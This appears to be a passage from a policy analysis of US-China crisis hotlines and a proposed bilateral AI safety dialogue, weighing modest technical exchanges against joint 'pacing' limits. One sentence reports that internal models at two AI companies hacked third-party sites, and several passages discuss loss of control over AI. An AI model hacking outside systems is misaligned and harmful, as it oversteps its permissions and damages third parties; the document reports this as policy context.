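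On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials said their first calls to Chinese contacts went unanswered. The maritime agreement did not help that day, but officers held a special meeting under it in September to discuss how to avoid another collision.

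The defence telephone link, agreed in 2008, was supposed to work better. To use it, one capital asks the other for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The officials may talk sooner if both want to. A similar time limit would make the AI channel useless against an attack that lasts only a few hours.

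In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. The US side phoned China. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time. Officials from the two armed forces spoke about 24 hours later.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. Regular tests of an AI line would therefore show that the equipment works and someone is on duty, but not that anyone will discuss an incident.

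China's best-known refusal to take a call came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, and Beijing said it was for weather research. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, the South China Morning Post reported. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

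RSIS (2023) argued that a quick call could have solved the problem, but that seems too hopeful, since American and Chinese diplomats had already been in touch about the balloon for several days and Austin was calling after the United States had shot it down. A conversation might still have reassured each side that the other planned nothing further.

### How China suspended military contacts, and where they stand now

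In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China responded by cancelling talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at Woodside in November 2023. In April 2024 Austin spoke to China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, in one of a series of resumed conversations (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

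By late 2026, most of the known channels were in use again.

| Channel | Earlier trouble | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety meetings | China cancelled them in August 2022; they resumed in April 2024 | Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 |
| Defence telephone link | Long delay in 2009; refused call in 2023 | No publicly known crisis call in 2026 |
| Working group on crisis communication | Only four meetings since October 2020 | Washington, 2–3 November 2026 |
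| Talks between regional commanders | China cancelled them in August 2022; they resumed in September 2024 | Meeting in Canada, reported in September 2026 |
| Memorandum on crisis communication | None yet | Agreed in principle in September 2026; apparently still unsigned |

The meeting in Canada was the first between the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, according to China.com's military news channel. Contact between the two commanders is useful because the Eastern Theatre Command would run any Chinese operation against Taiwan.

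At the Washington meeting, Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei. They discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the working group annual, though it has met four times in six years. The published American summary does not mention AI.

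Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) confirms the meeting and quotes defence spokesperson Chen Xi as saying that China "values strategic communication" with the US military. Reporters also asked Chen whether the US defence secretary might visit China, and the published remarks neither confirm nor rule out a visit.

At the Shanghai meeting, the two navies reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 rules over the past year and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

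### Two views of what a hotline is for

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that matters most when relations are at their worst, so they consider it reckless not to answer. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, called China's behaviour over the balloon "really dangerous" and accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States.

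Chinese officials more often treat contact as a reward for good behaviour. Fortune reports that Chinese leaders suspect the Americans of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. Their suspicion has some logic, because Beijing wants American ships and spy planes to stop operating close to China's coast. If a phone call can resolve any accident, the United States has less reason to keep them away.

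Another, more mundane explanation is that Chinese leaders decide sensitive matters slowly and collectively, so an officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything. This would explain the day's delay in 2009 and Sedney's experience with the duty staff, but not the balloon case, in which China clearly refused and gave a political reason.

If the problem with earlier hotlines is that duty officers lack authority, the two governments can give those on the AI channel more of it in advance. But better procedures won't help much if China refuses calls to make a point.

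### Cases that do not fit

China does sometimes talk when relations are bad. The working group on crisis communication first met in October 2020, after a year in which the two countries had argued over the pandemic and each had closed one of the other's consulates. Days later General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng. Milley had seen intelligence suggesting that Beijing feared an American attack, and he assured Li that none was coming. They spoke again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. These calls were very close to what Americans want a hotline for, but they were easier than those in 2001 and 2023 because nobody had died and Milley was offering reassurance.

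The United States has also withheld contact in protest. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back military exchanges after the 2001 collision, and in 2023 Washington called off a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken because of the balloon. Americans usually distinguish between a visit, which they may cancel, and an emergency call, which they think both sides should always take. But a Chinese official may think the two governments are doing the same thing.

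Not all Chinese experts reject crisis safeguards. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) cites a Chinese military specialist who says that good communication and emergency procedures can keep unexpected incidents from escalating. This is close to the Pentagon's view, although the specialist was speaking when relations were good.

The overall state of relations also does not explain some of China's refusals. In November 2024, Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos days after Biden and Xi met in Lima and made their statement on nuclear weapons. It was the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It had given the same reason in July 2024 for suspending nuclear arms control talks, yet agreed the next month to another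 round of AI talks.

China seems to refuse contact mainly over Taiwan or American military action, and less often over economic disputes. Officers from the two countries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in early April 2025, just as Trump announced his largest tariffs. They met there again in November 2026, two days after the US tightened its chip rules. One exception came in June 2023, when Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister and under American sanctions, refused to meet Austin.

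This is moderately encouraging for the incident channel, because Bessent and He Lifeng are used to talking during trade disputes. But if an AI agent got into a Chinese military network, the armed forces would probably want a say in the reply. If the incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous, the record suggests the Americans could not count on an answer.

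## Should the talks be narrow, ambitious or not held at all?

Hardly any of the American and Chinese experts who write about the AI dialogue want to cancel it, but they disagree about its purpose. Some Americans want specialists only to exchange technical advice. Others want the talks to lead to joint limits on the most dangerous systems. The doubters mostly accept that the two governments should talk, but they expect little from China and worry about what the United States might give up. Chinese experts are divided too, and many suspect that Washington is using safety as a pretext for holding China back.

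### The case for a modest exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly without negotiating. The specialists would discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI's possible role in making weapons, and failures such as faulty code that could cripple critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and tries to reduce them. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

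Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They think Biden and Xi each already wanted to keep humans in charge of those weapons, and that officials negotiated only over when and how to announce it. A statement like that doesn't depend on the other side keeping its word, but it changes little.

This approach is based on "AI safety in parallel", an idea from Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely, but officials could use the same reasoning to decide what to disclose. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing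 models, which he says has not dramatically slowed innovation.

Kyle Chan of Brookings would go slightly further. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, he wants official channels, limited sharing of information about incidents and "nonbinding safety guidelines". Castro (2025) points out in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* that none of this requires the two countries to have similar laws.

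Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks. He thinks such talks have become possible because China now does serious work on those risks. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

### The case for joint limits

Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough. People who want more ambitious talks think it already falls short, because AI is improving too fast for a gradual exchange.

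Their main proposal is "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced work so that safety research can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for it in an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories fear that models will do more and more of the work of building their successors, until development moves too fast for people to understand or control the results. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. They paused training but largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

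The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on keeping AI systems under control and making them do what people intend;
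- a statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control.

It also suggested that the Americans begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese. That would have been a good test of whether China's lack of interest in 2024 was genuine. The two governments agreed that month to set up an emergency line, but their September texts do not mention pacing.

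*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put a similar plan to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He would start with promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements, so both men have a commercial interest in them.

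The boldest proposal, made by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib in Lawfare in April 2025, is for the United States and China to build advanced AI in a joint laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because even the best model is of limited use to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies. This arrangement would remove the main reason to race. But the United States would have to give up the lead in computing power that both Biden and Trump have tried to protect, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have considered the proposal.

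Another proposal from April 2025 is more compatible with current policy. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that Washington can work with China on catastrophic risks while competing vigorously.

### Why some Americans doubt the talks

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) doubts that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" would do much to change China's behaviour. He wanted to judge the September summit by whether China kept its earlier promises. That summer, the Boeing deal from May was reportedly falling apart, and China had been slow to buy soybeans. Purchases of aircraft and soybeans are easy to count, so if China is slow to make them, there is little reason to trust it with promises that nobody can check.

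Chris McGuire, the former export-control official, explained his doubts at a May press briefing, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*. He expected China to repeat what it had done in Geneva, and warned of a "Chinese trap" in which Beijing would use safety talks to extract technology. He estimated that Chinese AI chips were about one-eighth as good as American ones and that China made about one-tenth as many. The H200 chips that Washington had by then approved for sale would have tripled the computing power China could add in 2026.

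Yet McGuire supports the talks, as long as they exclude chips and other technology. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he has also written that the talks should aim for agreements with "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He trusts China less than MacCarthy and Schonander do but wants more binding results. These views are consistent, because a government that distrusts its rival has more use for firm limits than for an exchange of advice.

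Harding doesn't call for cancelling the talks either. He wants officials to stay sceptical and reject any deal that weakens chip controls. Both men object mainly to what the United States might trade away, which is an argument for setting limits before the talks begin.

### What Chinese experts want

Ambassador Xie Feng gave the most optimistic Chinese view before the Beijing summit, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China collected several other views from the days around the summit. These views help shape the debate inside China but are not official policy.

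| Expert | What they want | What they warn about |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Exchanges on testing, practice exercises and a way to communicate about incidents | A "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University | More detailed rules based on the Lima statement, later extended to other nuclear powers | A total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic |
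| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods | The United States must not set the rules alone or use security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank | American and Chinese leadership of global AI governance | Loss of control could cause nuclear, biological or financial crises |

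Xiao and Cai want much the same narrow exchange as MacCarthy and Schonander. The main difference is that Cai insists on equal treatment. She also says that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. Her warning matters for joint limits because China presents itself as a champion of developing countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Some of these countries might see a US-China agreement to limit the most powerful models as such an instrument.

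Other Chinese commentators distrust the talks altogether. Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times (2026). He thinks the United States wants global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay on slowing AI a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had called for both cooperation with China and chip restrictions to slow its progress, so readers in Beijing had some reason to see the two proposals as parts of one plan.

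Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who favours an AI deal with China, gives another example in QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). In Beijing he reminded a counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans like to cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety, but Chinese listeners also remember that the Soviet Union did not survive it.

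In late August, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV asked the United States to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already largely met the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That assessment is too generous, because these are state measures and the federal government still keeps its testing framework secret.

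The Chinese will find it hard to separate export controls from the talks. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Even if the Americans keep chips off the agenda, the Chinese may still judge the talks by chip controls.

### Trump's own position

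Trump supports talking to China about AI but opposes global rules and almost any limit that might slow American companies. His administration proposed the incident channel, and he and Xi agreed to it.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, and two days later he repeated the point online, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

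Trump was even firmer on 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said.

Taken literally, this would rule out even the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects. Trump was probably thinking of combining the two countries' AI development, which nobody in his government had proposed. Still, American officials may now hesitate to show the Chinese anything useful.

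Trump's tone was milder in Shenzhen in November. He said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management but still opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also accepted "minimum guardrails" in principle, as long as they don't make the United States lose its lead. This leaves room for a modest exchange and perhaps a few narrow promises, but not for jointly pacing AI development.

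### Do the two governments share enough interests?

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared US and Chinese policy and company documents and found overlapping concerns, for example about whether AI systems are reliable. Shared concerns in documents are weak evidence of what governments will do, but both governments also have selfish reasons to cooperate.

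For China, the main reason is the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. The center thinks Beijing worries more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model than about Chinese labs, which the party believes it can control. If so, China has a strong interest in knowing how American companies test their models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the safety of Chinese systems affects Americans too, so the United States has the same interest in how Chinese companies test theirs.

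Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as hype or a pretext for denying China access. Later it began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. She thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to overtake the United States, so the same officials may want both stricter rules and faster development.

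The two countries' interests conflict much more over pacing. If both slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead, which is what Chen Xia fears. Trump fears that China will catch up, which it could do if American companies slowed down more because they are further ahead. A pacing agreement would have to set how much each country slows down, and it's hard to find terms that both governments would accept.

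### Could anyone check an agreement?

Harding's objection is strong against joint limits but weak against a modest exchange. If American specialists explain a testing method and learn one in return, they can try the Chinese method at home without needing to know whether China uses theirs.

Sheehan also thinks talks can build confidence without trust. American officials should not believe Chinese officials merely because they say they take a risk "very seriously", but detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has really thought about a problem. Such discussion is useful evidence of what Chinese officials know, but not of what they will do, because a government can understand a danger and still accept it.

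Joint limits would need much better evidence of compliance. Outsiders may be able to find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they can't see whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the machines, as they would with nuclear command systems.

The Cold War gives some reason for hope. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of monitoring limits on testing. The work helped the two countries agree on how to verify a stalled treaty, which came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could develop ways to verify limits on AI before their governments agree on any. Verification would be harder with AI, which gives off no signal comparable to that of a nuclear explosion.

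Until such methods exist, the two governments can make promises that are worthwhile even if the other side cheats. Publishing safety research is the best example. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build American safety methods into open models that people use everywhere. But a country that kept a promise to slow down while the other cheated could lose its lead.

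### Would the talks reveal too much or weaken export controls?

The best argument for the talks, in terms of US security, is that the United States would learn more about China's direction on AI. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former senior US officials consider the talks useful for this reason even if they produce nothing else. If American delegates hear which dangers worry their Chinese counterparts, they can better judge how Beijing would react to an incident.

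Chu went further and suggested that Americans who cut off contact would also lose the chance to learn about China's weaknesses and exploit them. This is a good argument for an American audience but would be a bad one to make in Beijing, because Chinese officials who think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses will say as little as possible.

Each side will also give away some information. Singer would bar the Americans from explaining how they get models to reveal sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge that makes models more capable in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to ask AI developers beforehand what is safe to say. With rules like these, a modest exchange should do the United States little harm.

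Secrecy can also do harm. Anthropic has let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software, but none of them is Chinese. Paul Triolo, the consultant, argues in the DigiChina forum that Washington should at least consider helping China defend its critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he has elsewhere called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". The two governments could still warn each other about specific flaws in software that both countries use, without either gaining access to the other's models.

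There is little sign so far that the AI talks have weakened export controls. The Trump administration loosened its policy on H200 chips before it agreed to the talks, and tightened other chip rules after the first session. In May, McGuire complained more convincingly that the administration had frozen all new technology controls and that Beijing "massively benefits". But the freeze was part of the trade truce and would probably have happened without the AI talks.

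It is also unclear how much China would give for American chips. Trump said after the Beijing summit that Xi had told him he wanted China to make its own. Chinese chips already made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were still among Xi's main requests in September, so McGuire and Harding have reason to stay wary. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if China asks for chips in return for safety measures, because a government that makes its models safer only as a concession will do it badly.

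### Would talks slow the race?

Each government cites the other as the reason it can't slow down. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The center saw some hope in this, because he would lose his stated reason if China were willing to slow down. It also acknowledged that the Americans might refuse anyway, and Trump's remarks later that month suggest that they would.

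Supporters of a modest exchange hope it would at least make the race less reckless. Sheehan argues that if leaders know nothing about the other side's safety work, they will assume it does none. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each government to know enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither can use suspicion as an excuse to rush ahead. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, hopes the dialogue could be a first step away from an all-out contest.

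This is plausible, but the effect is probably small. Thorbecke notes that AI companies seem to feel more pressure from one another than from China. If she is right, an agreement with China would not be enough to make all American laboratories slow down, because they would keep racing each other even if Washington were completely reassured about Beijing. Companies can also sometimes slow down without an agreement. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

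For now, the talks are more likely to accompany the AI race than to slow it. That lowers what they can be expected to achieve, but they are still worth holding because warnings and better tests are useful even if the race doesn't slow. The greater danger is that the two governments hold meetings instead of acting at home. According to ABC News, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks Trump and Xi could help just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, which would "create political space" for others to do more.

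People who favour a modest exchange and those who want joint limits disagree mainly about how much time is left. MacCarthy and Schonander would build confidence gradually before discussing red lines. The Center for American Progress fears that by then it could be too late. A modest exchange can begin now because neither president has to change his mind about slowing down. Engineers could use it to work on methods for checking limits, so that the presidents would not have to rely on each other's word alone if an accident changed their minds.
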